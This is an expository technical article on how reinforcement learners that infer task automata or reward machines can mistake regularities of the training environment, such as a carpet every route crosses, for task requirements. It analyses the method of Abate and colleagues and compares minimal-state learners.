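# Environmental Regularities Mistaken for Task Requirements in Learned Specifications

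## Tasks, environments and the automata that describe tasks

A learned specification is a rule, inferred from experience, for which sequences of events complete a task. Environmental bias occurs when the learner includes in this rule something that only the layout or physics of its training environment made necessary. For example, a robot that has only ever reached a staircase by crossing a carpet may conclude that crossing the carpet first is part of its task. This mistake has no consequences in the training house, but in a house with no carpet, or with a carpet in a distant room, the robot may make a pointless detour or never count its task as done. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022) describe this error in automata that an agent learns from its own episodes, in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*. A related error occurs in learned reward functions.

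The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Stating the problem exactly requires a model of the environment, which describes what can happen, and a separate specification, which defines what counts as success.

### Labelled environments and traces

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A labelled MDP adds names for the features that a task might refer to. In the definition of Abate and colleagues, with the set of actions written Act, it is a tuple

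M = (S, Act, s₀, P, R, γ, AP, L).

S is the set of states (in a grid world, the cells) and s₀ is the state where the agent starts. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. R is the reward function, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. AP is a finite list of features such as "carpet" and "stairs". The labelling function L maps each state to the set of features present there, which is the empty set ∅ for a bare cell.

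An episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ produces a trace ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, where ℓₜ = L(sₜ). The trace records the features the agent met, in order, but not its exact positions. A trace is attainable in an environment if some sequence of states and actions there produces it, with P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) > 0 at every step. Attainability therefore depends on the dynamics and on where the labels lie, not on the task. If every route to the stairs crosses a carpet, then "bare floor, bare floor, stairs" is a well-formed sequence of labels that no agent in that house will observe. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the term partial reachability for a closely related difficulty, which is that some transitions in the machine that describes the task may never occur in a given environment.

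### Rewards that depend on history

Many tasks give a reward only after the agent completes several steps in the right order. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) illustrates this with OfficeWorld, a 12 by 9 grid containing a coffee machine and an office. The agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office, and 0 otherwise. In the sample episode, it starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and moves down twice into the office. The trace is ∅, {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office}, and the reward is 1. If the agent had walked straight down from its starting cell, it would have made the same last move into the same cell but earned a reward of 0.

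No function of the last state, the last action and the next state can return both values. Such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history and not only on the latest transition. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives everyday examples, such as rewarding a robot for bringing coffee only after a request, or for entering a restricted area only once it has permission.

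Most methods for solving MDPs assume that the reward does not depend on history. When it does, the standard remedy is to add just enough of the history to the state to determine the reward. If the agent is rewarded only the first time it reaches a goal, for example, one extra bit is enough to record whether it has been there before. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives this example and credits the general approach to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996). For longer tasks, an automaton tracks the relevant history.

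A deterministic finite automaton is a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F): a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ and a set F of accepting states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moving from state q to state δ(q, σ) on reading σ. It accepts the sequence if it finishes in a state in F and rejects it otherwise. A task automaton is a deterministic finite automaton whose symbols are sets of features from AP, so that it can read traces. Its states record the agent's progress, and acceptance means that the agent has completed the task.

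The automata of Abate and colleagues read only the labels of the cells that the agent enters, whereas those of Parac and colleagues also read the label of the starting cell. The choice makes no difference when the starting cell has an empty label and the automaton ignores empty labels.

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that outputs rewards instead of accepting or rejecting its input. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the simple version as a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ). U is the set of states, u₀ is the initial state, F is the set of terminal states, δᵤ(u, ℓ) gives the next state on reading label ℓ, and δᵣ(u, ℓ) gives the reward as a number. In the general version, each state outputs a reward function instead. A task automaton becomes a simple reward machine if every transition into an accepting state gives a reward of 1, every other transition gives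 0, and the episode ends on acceptance. Reward machines can express any Markovian reward with a single state, and many history-dependent rewards with more states. They cannot express a reward that requires open-ended counting, such as one that depends on how many times the agent has visited a cell.

The product MDP runs the environment and the task automaton together. Its states are pairs ⟨s, q⟩, where s says where the agent is and q says how far the task has got. It starts in ⟨s₀, q₀⟩, and its dynamics are

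P⊗(⟨s′, q′⟩ | ⟨s, q⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment's transitions are unchanged, and the automaton updates its state by reading the label of the new cell. The reward is 1 when q′ is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Being in the office after fetching coffee and being there without it are now two different states, so the reward now depends only on the latest transition. Thiébaux and colleagues state that, in general, a policy for a suitably enlarged MDP has exactly the same value when translated back to the original problem. Solving the product therefore solves the task. The drawback is a larger state space, since a house of 25 cells and an automaton of five states make 125 product states.

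Some designers also reward partial progress. *LANTERN* (2026), a paper on transfer between tasks, uses the same product and allows a reward each time the automaton changes state, not only when it accepts.

### One house and two automata

Abate and colleagues use the example of a five-by-five house in which an agent has to collect coffee, take it to a guest on a couch, turn on the television and go upstairs. The house also has carpets, which don't affect success. A smaller task in a smaller house is enough to show the structure.

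In House 1, the agent moves up, down, left or right, and the only named features are "carpet" and "stairs". The only open cell beside the stairs is carpeted. The agent starts on a bare cell. When it reaches the stairs, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The true task is to reach the stairs by any route, over any kind of floor.

Automaton A describes that task. It has two states, the starting state q₀ and the accepting state q₁. If a label ℓ contains "stairs", the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁, written δ(q₀, ℓ) = q₁. Otherwise it stays in q₀, written δ(q₀, ℓ) = q₀.

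Automaton A′ describes the task "step on carpet, then reach the stairs". It has three states, p₀, p₁ and p₂, of which only p₂ is accepting. It starts in p₀ and stays there until it reads "carpet", which moves it to p₁. It then stays in p₁ until it reads "stairs", which moves it to p₂. Reaching the stairs while the automaton is still in p₀ changes nothing.

Suppose the agent starts two cells from the carpet and walks directly to the stairs. Its trace is ∅, ∅, {carpet}, {stairs}, and both automata begin reading at the second label.

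| Move | Label read | State of A | State of A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | q₀ | p₀ |
| 1 | ∅ | q₀ | p₀ |
| 2 | {carpet} | q₀ | p₁ |
| 3 | {stairs} | q₁ (accepts) | p₂ (accepts) |

Both automata accept on the third move, when the reward arrives, and they agree on every other episode in House 1, but they specify different tasks. The carpet step in A′ is a spurious requirement, a step that the specification requires and the true task does not.

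### Why people want explicit specifications

An automaton takes effort to write or learn, and a plain reward signal is simpler, but one advantage of an automaton is that it splits a task into parts. Toro Icarte and colleagues train a separate sub-policy for each arrow of a reward machine. They also reuse experience across the machine's states. For example, when an agent reaches the office without coffee, it has not completed anything, but their method stores the route it found for the stage when the agent will be carrying coffee.

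A reward machine can greatly improve an agent's learning. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used a large pretrained model to write reward machines from plain-language descriptions. One test was a Minecraft-like world where the environment rewards only mining a diamond, and the agent must first gather wood, stone and iron. With intermediate rewards from the generated machine, the agent consistently completed the whole sequence. The same learning algorithm made minimal progress without the machine.

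People also want readable specifications. Abate and colleagues say that a human can inspect a learned automaton and verify that it contains no misspecification. For specifications in formal logic, the evidence is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether given specifications would guarantee a win in a grid version of capture the flag. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for constraints on how things change over time. Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would be expected to score about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval and were wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues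 also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) raises the same doubt about linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic and is common in robotics.

Those formulas were 17 to 49 symbols long, and A′ is far easier to follow. A reader who already knows that the job is to get upstairs will see at once that the carpet does not belong, but someone using the automaton to find out what the job is cannot make that check.

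The third reason is transfer, which means using what an agent learned in one environment to do the same task in another. Abate and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned in one house to pick up a key before opening a door can probably use that knowledge in other houses. Their automata apply to any labelled MDP that contains the features the task needs.

Transfer has limits even when the specification is right. Creus Castanver and colleagues report success on unseen tasks without further training, but only when those tasks are new combinations of familiar sub-goals within the same domain. Someone must also build a labelling function by hand to connect the labels to each new environment. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, identify this as an obstacle to wider use and replace the hand-built function with a model that recognises features in images.

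Their system also deliberately includes facts about the environment in the specification. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, the generated machine includes the unlocking step even where the task does not require it, so that a false detection of an open drawer cannot end the task early. This is a sensible guard against faulty detectors while the drawer has a lock. In a room where the drawer has no lock, the step would be a spurious requirement, though one the designers had knowingly added.

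In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) make the best-known argument that specifications carry over from one environment to another. They compare an MDP to the input of a program, a reward function to the program and the resulting policy to its output, and they want "the same program to work across all possible inputs". A small example shows that reward functions fail this test. An agent has two actions and must maximise its chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state. The first action passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but otherwise the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The second action is right for every p below 1, because the first always touches a bad state.

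Now try to produce that choice with rewards: +1 for the goal, −r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. The first action is worth 0.8 − r. A penalty of r at every step for ever adds up to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, so the second action is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The second beats the first only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left-hand side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The floor is more slippery but the task is the same, and the reward function no longer expresses it. The logical formula "no bad state until the goal" expresses the task at both values of p. Littman and colleagues conclude that such specifications are independent of the environment. They propose a variant of linear temporal logic whose operators expire at random, because in some environments an agent cannot learn to satisfy the classical formulas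 from any bounded amount of experience.

Their claim concerns specifications written by hand, as all the formulas in the paper are. The paper mentions inferring specifications from behaviour only as future work. The argument establishes that a formula keeps its meaning when the dynamics change. This is as true of A′ as of A, because the definition of A′ mentions no house and A′ gives a definite verdict on any trace from any building. But a learner that arrives at A′ after training in House 1 got the carpet step from the house, not from the task, and A′ keeps that step when it is used in other buildings.

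## How a necessity of the environment enters the learned task

In House 1, a learner observes which cell the agent enters at each move, which labels the cell carries and whether a reward arrives. It never observes the state of the task automaton. It can rule out a wrong automaton only if that automaton would have given a different reward in some episode. Automaton A′, with its carpet step, gives the right reward in every episode.

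### When two automata fit the same data

The language L(A) of an automaton A is the set of label sequences that A accepts. Let T be the set of traces attainable in the training environment. The traces below omit the starting cell's label because neither automaton reads it.

Suppose the agent follows a policy π, and let hₜ be everything it has observed by time t. The probability of a whole episode is then a product with three factors for each move:

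π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × 1{rₜ₊₁ = v(ℓ₁ … ℓₜ₊₁)}.

The policy gives the probability of the action, and the dynamics give the probability of the next cell. The last factor is 1 if the reward matches the automaton's verdict v on the labels so far (1 for accept, 0 for reject), and 0 otherwise. Only this factor depends on the task, so if A and A′ give the same verdict on every trace the agent can produce, replacing A with A′ leaves the probability of every episode unchanged, whatever the policy.

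The converse also holds. If the automata disagree on some attainable trace, take the shortest such trace. Some sequence of actions produces it with positive probability, and the reward on its last move then differs. So two automata produce the same data under every policy exactly when

L(A) ∩ T = L(A′) ∩ T.

Abate and colleagues call two product MDPs observationally equivalent, written M ⊗ A ≅ M ⊗ A′, if, for every sequence of actions, each sequence of observations has the same probability in both. An observation here is the agent's cell paired with a reward of 0 or 1. They show that automata with the same language always give observationally equivalent products. The condition above is weaker than requiring the same language, because the two languages may differ in any way outside T.

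House 1 meets the condition. The stairs end the episode, so "stairs" can only be the last label of a trace, and the label before it must be "carpet". Suppose again that the agent starts two cells from the carpet. Four label sequences reach the stairs for the first time on the third move, if no cell has two labels:

| Labels read | A | A′ | Attainable in House 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅, {carpet}, {stairs} | accepts | accepts | yes |
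| {carpet}, {carpet}, {stairs} | accepts | accepts | no, the carpet is two moves away |
| {carpet}, ∅, {stairs} | accepts | accepts | no, no bare cell adjoins the stairs |
| ∅, ∅, {stairs} | accepts | rejects | no, no bare cell adjoins the stairs |

The automata disagree only about the last sequence, which the house cannot produce.

To check episodes of every length, run the house and both automata together. In its simplest form House 1 is a corridor of four cells: the bare starting cell c₀, a bare cell c₁, the carpet c₂ and the stairs c₃. Combining four cells with two states of A and three of A′ gives 24 triples, but the agent can reach only six of them:

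- ⟨c₀, q₀, p₀⟩ and ⟨c₁, q₀, p₀⟩, before it has touched the carpet
- ⟨c₂, q₀, p₁⟩, on the carpet
- ⟨c₁, q₀, p₁⟩ and ⟨c₀, q₀, p₁⟩, if it turns back
- ⟨c₃, q₁, p₂⟩, on the stairs.

Both automata accept in the last triple, and neither accepts in the other five. No episode of any length separates them.

Deliberate experiments do not help either. To test whether the carpet is irrelevant, an agent would have to reach the stairs without crossing it, which is impossible in House 1. Every policy there earns the same expected return under A as under A′, so the best policies are the same and the agent loses no reward by adopting the wrong automaton. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) proves that two machines with random rewards have the same optimal policy if they are equivalent in expectation.

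A and A′ are only two of many candidates. A third would require carpet on the move immediately before the stairs. A specification fits the data if it accepts the traces in L(A) ∩ T and rejects the rest of T. It may accept or reject any sequence outside T. The true specification lies between the strictest candidate, which accepts only L(A) ∩ T, and the loosest, which also accepts every sequence that the environment cannot produce. Both extremes are ordinary task automata, because a finite automaton can recognise exactly the attainable traces of a labelled MDP, as Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) show in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. This automaton needs at most 2ⁿ states for an MDP with n states.

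### The arrows that an environment never uses

The same ambiguity appears in an automaton's graph. Abate and colleagues define the MDP-restricted task automaton as the part of the graph containing the arrows that at least one attainable trace uses.

In House 1, the agent can follow every arrow in A. In A′, it can follow every arrow except the one for reading "stairs" in state p₀, because it cannot reach the stairs before the carpet. That arrow leads back to p₀. If it led to the accepting state p₂ instead, A′ would give the same verdicts as A in any house where carpet and stairs are on separate cells.

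Proposition 3 of the paper describes the most a learner can recover when it already has a model of the product MDP with the right structure, observationally equivalent to the true one, and can see both parts of each state ⟨s, q⟩. Such a learner can recover the restricted automaton but may not be able to recover the full one. Abate and colleagues prove this in an appendix by giving a procedure. The agent explores with a policy that gives every action a positive probability. For each possible transition from ⟨s, q⟩ to ⟨s′, q′⟩, the learner draws an arrow from q to q′ and labels it L(s′). After going through all the transitions, the learner has every arrow that an attainable trace can use, but no information about where the others lead.

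The arrows in a restricted automaton can still combine into sequences that the environment cannot produce. In House 1, for example, A keeps every arrow, so its restricted version still accepts ∅, ∅, {stairs}, which the house cannot produce. The product MDP generates only attainable traces, and those that end in acceptance form the smaller set L(A) ∩ T. Abate and colleagues equate the product's language with the restricted automaton's. This is correct only if the restricted automaton is taken to accept only attainable traces, but they define it more broadly, as a part of the graph.

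The central result, Theorem 1, is that the automaton a learner extracts from a product MDP may not be unique. For a true automaton A there can be a different automaton A′ with M ⊗ A ≅ M ⊗ A′, whether or not the two have the same language. If they do, the difference is harmless, since one automaton may have duplicate states that a standard minimisation algorithm merges. If their languages differ, the automata describe different tasks, and minimisation cannot reduce them to the same automaton.

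The proof is a counterexample in the five-by-five house, which also contains a book. Suppose the agent earns its reward by reaching the book. The true automaton has two states and one step, "reach the book". A rival automaton has three states and two steps, "carpet" and then "book". Every path to the book crosses a carpet immediately before it, and the reward arrives only at the book, so the reward signal cannot show whether the carpet was required. An agent already at the book could reach it again without crossing carpet, but the episode has ended by then.

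By Corollary 1, it is in general impossible to verify that a given automaton is the one used to form the product, even when M and M ⊗ A are known. Better estimates of the transition probabilities therefore do not solve this problem. In House 1, a learner that knows the exact dynamics still cannot tell from the evidence whether the automaton is A or A′.

Full exploration identifies the language of the task if the agent can produce every sequence of labels, because L(A) ∩ T then equals L(A). An open floor where each kind of cell adjoins every other kind would allow this. The ambiguity grows as the environment rules out more sequences.

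The theorem establishes that A and A′ fit equally well. Which one a learner returns then depends on its biases, such as a bias toward fewer states. The theorem therefore does not imply the further claim by Abate and colleagues that automaton-learning algorithms will treat both labels as necessary because they cannot determine which one matters.

### Where the necessity comes from

The carpet is only one way an environment can leave sequences out of T. Four ways are easy to construct, and they lead to different mistakes.

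**A place that every route crosses.** The carpet is an example of this case, which can be detected from a map alone. If deleting all the carpeted cells leaves no route from the start to the stairs, every successful trace contains "carpet". This can happen even when no single carpeted cell lies on every route. For example, if stairs in the middle of a room have carpet on all four sides, the agent can reach them from any side, but every approach produces the label "carpet".

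**An order fixed by irreversible actions.** Suppose a robot must collect a key and a lamp in either order. It starts upstairs, where the key is. The lamp is in the cellar, and the only way down is a chute the robot cannot climb back up. Every successful trace then contains the key before the lamp, so the specification "key, then lamp" fits the data as well as "key and lamp in either order". Both objects are required, but the order is spurious. The ordered version is also the smaller automaton, with three states. The correct version needs four, to record whether the robot has neither object, only the key, only the lamp, or both.

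In some environments, two labels always occur together. Suppose the coffee machine stands on the only tiled cell in the house. The agent then reads either {coffee, tiles} or ∅. If it earns a reward on that cell, four simple specifications fit: reach the coffee, reach the tiles, reach a cell with both, or reach a cell with either. A learner that chooses "reach the tiles" has replaced the feature that matters with one that happened to be in the same place, rather than added a step to the task.

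When the environment never permits an event, the traces cannot show how the task treats that event. A task may be to reach the stairs without stepping on a wet floor. In a dry house, no trace contains "wet", so "reach the stairs" fits the data equally well. Conversely, if the owner does not mind wet floors, a learner could still return a specification that forbids them, and nothing in the dry house would contradict it. Similarly, an owner may be happy for the robot to use the stairs or a lift, but a house without a lift gives no evidence that the lift would count.

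All four depend on the labels as well as on the dynamics. If the designer leaves "carpet" out of the list of features, no automaton over the remaining labels can spuriously require carpet. But if the carpet does matter, the same omission makes the task impossible to express.

Some necessities hold well beyond the training environment. Abate and colleagues give picking up a key before opening a door as an example of transferable knowledge, but this may be a fact about locks and not a demand of the task. An agent whose task is only to enter a room must still fetch the key if the door is locked. For that task, the key step is a spurious requirement, but it does harm only where the door is unlocked.

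Some methods record facts about the environment on purpose. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) deals with agents that cannot see the full state and need a machine as memory. Its method looks for a machine that predicts what is possible and impossible in the environment, at the level of the labels. This suits an agent that stays in that environment, but someone who read the machine as a description of the task alone would mistake some of those predictions for requirements.

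### When the step really is required

A careful learner should not discard every step that the environment forces, though the carpet example may suggest otherwise. In a slightly different example, two owners have identical houses. In each house, the kitchen has a single door with a mat in front of it, and a robot earns a reward of 1 for completing its task.

One owner wants the robot in the kitchen and does not care about the mat, so the true specification is "reach the kitchen". The other owner wants the robot to wipe its wheels before it comes in, so the true specification is "mat, then kitchen". These are automata A and A′ with new labels. In both houses, the robot crosses the mat on every visit and the reward arrives at the same moment, so the data from the two houses have the same distribution under every policy.

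A learning rule takes data and returns a specification, perhaps with some randomness. Because the data have the same distribution in both houses, the rule returns "reach the kitchen" with the same probability p in both. It is right with probability p for the owner who does not care about the mat, and with probability at most 1 − p for the owner who does, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both houses. A deterministic rule that is right in one house is always wrong in the other. These limits hold for any number of episodes.

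If the learner returns "reach the kitchen" to the owner who wants clean wheels, its specification has a missing requirement, a step that the true task demands but the specification omits because that step always occurred in the training house. A spurious requirement makes the learned specification reject sequences that the true one accepts, and a missing requirement makes it accept sequences that the true one rejects. When the two specifications are indistinguishable, all of these sequences lie outside T, so neither error shows in training.

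A single specification can contain both errors. If the true task is to reach the coffee and the learner returns "reach the tiles", the learned specification rejects a coffee machine on a wooden floor and accepts a tiled bathroom.

A learner can guard against one of the errors, but doing so exposes it to the other. The strictest candidate, which accepts only L(A) ∩ T, never has a missing requirement, because everything it accepts completes the task. But it also rejects every sequence that the training environment could not produce, so it turns accidental features of the house into requirements. The loosest candidate accepts all of those sequences, so it never has a spurious requirement, but some of the sequences it accepts do not complete the task. In House 1, for example, the agent's first move always ends on a bare cell. The loosest candidate learned there would therefore count the task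 as done if a robot in another house moved from its starting cell onto carpet on its first move. Any choice between these extremes is a guess about cases that the learner has not seen.

People make this guess easily because they know from outside the episodes what mats and carpets are for. A learner could have that knowledge too, for example from text, but it would then be using more than the data. Even that knowledge is of limited use in the two-owner case, since the houses and labels are the same and only the owners' wishes differ. A house with a second door and no mat would supply the missing evidence.

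### What more exploration can settle

A learner can also arrive at A′ because it has explored too little, and more episodes correct that mistake. Let D be the set of traces the agent has observed so far, which is usually a small part of T. If A and A′ disagree on a trace in T but not yet in D, the agent can still encounter it.

Suppose the stairs have a second entrance behind a sofa, where the floor is bare. If an agent squeezes past the sofa, its trace contains "stairs" and no "carpet". The agent receives a reward of 1 where A′ predicts 0, so this one episode refutes A′. If a random explorer uses the second entrance in 1% of its successful episodes, the chance that 300 successful episodes all cross the carpet is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For 1,000 successful episodes, the chance is less than one in 20,000. House 1 has no second entrance, so the chance there is 100% for any number of successful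 episodes.

More episodes help only if they can reach the informative trace. An agent that has settled on the carpeted route and never tries another action will not find the gap behind the sofa. Episodes can also be too short: if the bare route takes 40 moves and every episode ends after 30, no number of episodes will include it. With episodes of length m, the algorithm of Corazza and colleagues is guaranteed to explore every trajectory attainable within that length infinitely often. The guarantee does not cover longer trajectories, and no guarantee could cover trajectories that the environment rules out.

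In experiments by Abate and colleagues, an agent that chose its actions at random explored every state of the product MDP when episodes were long enough for it to complete the task in 20–50% of them. They used 275 episodes of 34 moves for a three-by-three grid and a three-state automaton, and 2,000 episodes of 140 moves for a five-by-five grid and a five-state automaton. Exploration on this scale can give a learner the right structure for the product MDP, but Theorem 1 applies even to a learner that has it.

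How long an episode might have to be is also a question with a definite answer. Xu and colleagues prove that if two reward machines disagree on any attainable label sequence, they disagree on one of bounded length. For task automata, the method of running everything together gives a simple bound. Each moment of an episode corresponds to a triple ⟨s, q, q′⟩ of a cell, a state of A and a state of A′. The shortest route to a triple in which only one automaton accepts never visits the same triple twice. It therefore takes at most

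|S| × |Q| × |Q′| − 1

moves, where the vertical bars give the number of cells or states. In the four-cell corridor the bound is 4 × 2 × 3 − 1 = 23 moves. In a house of 25 cells it is 149.

Anyone who knows the dynamics can therefore check whether insufficient exploration is the cause by listing the triples that the agent can reach and looking for one where the automata disagree. If there is one, the agent should try the route to it next. Otherwise, no episode in that environment can distinguish the two specifications. A learner that has to estimate the dynamics from its own experience must apply this test with care, because a door it has never tried looks the same in its data as a wall.

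## Which of several indistinguishable specifications a learner picks

A learner has to return one automaton even when its data fit many, so its selection rule determines whether training in House 1 produces A, A′ or something else. Most learners that observe rewards select specifications that are small in some sense, such as having few states or using few labels. Such a rule correctly leaves out the carpet, but it would also leave out a mat that matters to the task.

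### Extracting an automaton from episodes

Abate and colleagues estimate the product MDP from episodes, extract an automaton from that product, and then try to remove environmental bias from the automaton.

During the first step, the agent sees its cell and its reward but not the state of the task automaton. If the agent follows a fixed policy, the product becomes a hidden Markov model, which is a random process that an observer sees only in part. The Baum–Welch algorithm fits such models. It starts with a guess at the transition probabilities and uses the guess to calculate, for each moment of each episode, how likely the agent was to be in each hidden state and to make each hidden move. It then re-estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

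(expected number of moves from i to j) / (expected number of departures from i),

and repeats both calculations until the estimates settle.

To save time, Abate and colleagues give the algorithm a good starting guess. They first let the agent act at random and estimate the dynamics of the house alone. They then start the algorithm with k copies of the house, one for each state of the automaton. They give every move between copies a small positive probability, so that fitting can show where the agent passes from one copy to another. In the product of House 1 with A′, for example, the agent passes from the first copy to the second when it steps on the carpet, and from the second to the third when it reaches the stairs.

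The designer has to guess k, which must be at least the true number of automaton states. A guess that is too high only produces duplicate states. Abate and colleagues base their guess on the smallest number of distinct labels the agent needed in successful episodes. In House 1, every successful episode contains both "carpet" and "stairs". If each label might mark one step of the task, the guess is three states, which is enough to represent A′.

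Baum–Welch searches for the model that gives the observations the highest probability. A and A′ give every episode in House 1 the same probability, so neither scores higher on this criterion. If the algorithm can represent either, its starting guess determines which one it approaches.

The second step turns the product into an automaton. Abate and colleagues give each move in the product the label of the cell it enters. Several moves from one product state may then share a label, but a deterministic automaton must respond to all of them in the same way. Their method, Cone Lumping, therefore merges the states that these moves lead to, and repeats this until nothing is left to merge. In the worst case its running time grows with the cube of the number of product states, whereas the textbook method can take exponential time. For 125 product states, the cube is about two million and 2¹²⁵ is about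 4 × 10³⁷.

This step can add a carpet requirement even when the first step has found the right product. Suppose the four-cell version of House 1 is combined with the true automaton A, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. From the starting cell c₀, the agent can stay there or move to c₁. Both moves produce the label ∅, so Cone Lumping merges the two cells. It never merges the carpeted cell with a bare one, because moves into them carry different labels. The extracted automaton has three states, for bare floor, carpet and stairs. The only arrow into the stairs state comes from the carpet state, so the automaton requires the agent to step on carpet immediately before the stairs.

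Standard minimisation keeps this step because reading "stairs" leads to acceptance from the carpet state but to rejection from the bare-floor state, which has no arrow for that input.

### Guessing that a label is irrelevant

The third step addresses this problem. For each label, the procedure guesses that the label has no effect on the task. It merges any two states joined by an arrow with that label, and checks whether the smaller automaton still gives the right verdict on every observed trace. Applied to the three-state automaton from House 1, the guesses turn out as follows:

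| Label guessed irrelevant | States merged | Verdicts on observed traces |
|---|---|---|
| {carpet} | bare floor and carpet | all correct, so the merge stands |
| {stairs} | carpet and stairs | wrong, because the automaton now accepts on the carpet, where the reward was 0 |

Merging bare floor with carpet produces automaton A, which has two states and one step, "reach the stairs". Starting from A′ gives the same result because the carpet arrow joins p₀ to p₁.

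Abate and colleagues describe this step as counterfactual reasoning. Among the automata that fit, they aim to select the one that needs the fewest labels to explain its behaviour. If deleting a label produces a wrong verdict, the check shows that the label matters. But it cannot show that a label is irrelevant, because it uses only traces from the training house, and the trace that would reveal the label's importance may be unattainable there.

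In the doormat example, the procedure can delete a real requirement. If the owner wants the robot to wipe its wheels, the true specification is "mat, then kitchen". The procedure tentatively merges the states before and after the mat, as if the mat had no effect, which leaves "reach the kitchen". It keeps this shorter specification because no recorded episode contradicts it. It makes the same deletion when the owner does not care about the mat, and in that case the deletion is correct.

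Sometimes the rule does not determine which label to delete. Suppose the task is to collect coffee and then go to the office, and the only way to the coffee machine is through a one-way turnstile that leads nowhere else. "Turnstile, then office" and "coffee, then office" both fit, and each needs two labels. The procedure can delete either the turnstile or the coffee, but not both, so the result depends on which it tries to delete first. If it tries the coffee first, the learned specification requires the agent to pass through the turnstile instead of collecting coffee.

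Abate and colleagues note that the procedure removes only labels that never matter, so a label that matters at one step of the task is kept at every step. Suppose an owner wants the robot to wipe its wheels on a carpet, fetch coffee and go upstairs, in that order, and the only way to the stairs crosses the same carpet. A learner may infer "carpet, coffee, carpet, stairs", in which the second carpet step is spurious. The procedure keeps both carpet steps, because deleting "carpet" altogether would give the wrong verdict on an agent that fetches coffee with dirty wheels and then goes upstairs, which should earn nothing. Abate and colleagues suggest looking for groups of cells that completely surround another label and testing whether each group is necessary. This would find the carpet around the stairs, but the test would still rely on traces from the same house.

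### What the experiments measured

The experiments used square grids of up to five by five cells and task automata of three to five states. The simplest task was to get coffee and then go upstairs. The Baum–Welch step took almost all the time, from 26 seconds for the smallest combination to about 19 hours for the largest. On the largest, Cone Lumping took 0.43 seconds and removing environmental bias took 0.8 milliseconds.

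Abate and colleagues compared their first step with an existing learner that uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that make a logical formula true. Both received the same episodes from a three-by-three grid.

| States in the task automaton | Baum–Welch step | SAT-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 s | 64 s |
| 4 | 382 s | 18,188 s |
| 5 | 5,233 s | no result after 150,000 s |

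Of six existing implementations of automaton learners tried on the three-state task, only this SAT-based one recovered the right automaton. Two returned a wrong automaton, and the other three timed out or failed with an error.

These results show that the method is fast for its class and can recover small automata, but not how well the last step separates task requirements from regularities of the houses. The 0.8 milliseconds is a running time, and the paper doesn't report how many spurious labels were removed, how many real ones were lost, or any test in a second environment.

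The closest thing to such a test is a thought experiment in an appendix, which Abate and colleagues did not run. It imagines moving the agent from a three-by-three grid with two carpeted cells to one with no carpets. The agent would relearn the part of the product that involves those two cells, apply Cone Lumping again and find that the old automaton still applies. Because the imagined agent learns from new episodes in the second grid, the scenario does not test what would happen if the agent relied on the old automaton. An agent could also discover in the first grid that the carpet does not matter, because the stairs adjoin the uncarpeted centre cell as well as the carpeted cells on either side.

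### Learners that seek the fewest states

Many automaton learners look for the smallest machine that fits their data. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* alternates between training a policy and revising a reward machine. The learner collects every episode whose rewards contradict its current machine, then looks for a machine with the fewest states that fits all the collected episodes. To find one, it gives a SAT solver a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits. It starts at k = 1 and increases k until the solver succeeds. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) uses the same search for agents that are unsure which labels their surroundings carry.

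In House 1, this search returns A. A task automaton with one state must accept everything or reject everything, so the search needs at least two. With two states, the data determine the arrow for every label that the house produces, leaving open only labels that it never produces, such as a single cell with both carpet and stairs. The trace ∅ and the trace ∅, {carpet} earned no reward, so ∅ and {carpet} must leave the automaton in its only non-accepting state. The trace ∅, {carpet}, {stairs} earned a reward, so {stairs} must lead to the accepting state. These are the arrows of A. A′ has three states, so the search stops before reaching it.

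This contradicts the claim by Abate and colleagues that automaton-learning algorithms will treat both labels as necessary. The claim fits the output of their second step, but a learner that minimizes the number of states drops the carpet label without any procedure for handling environmental bias.

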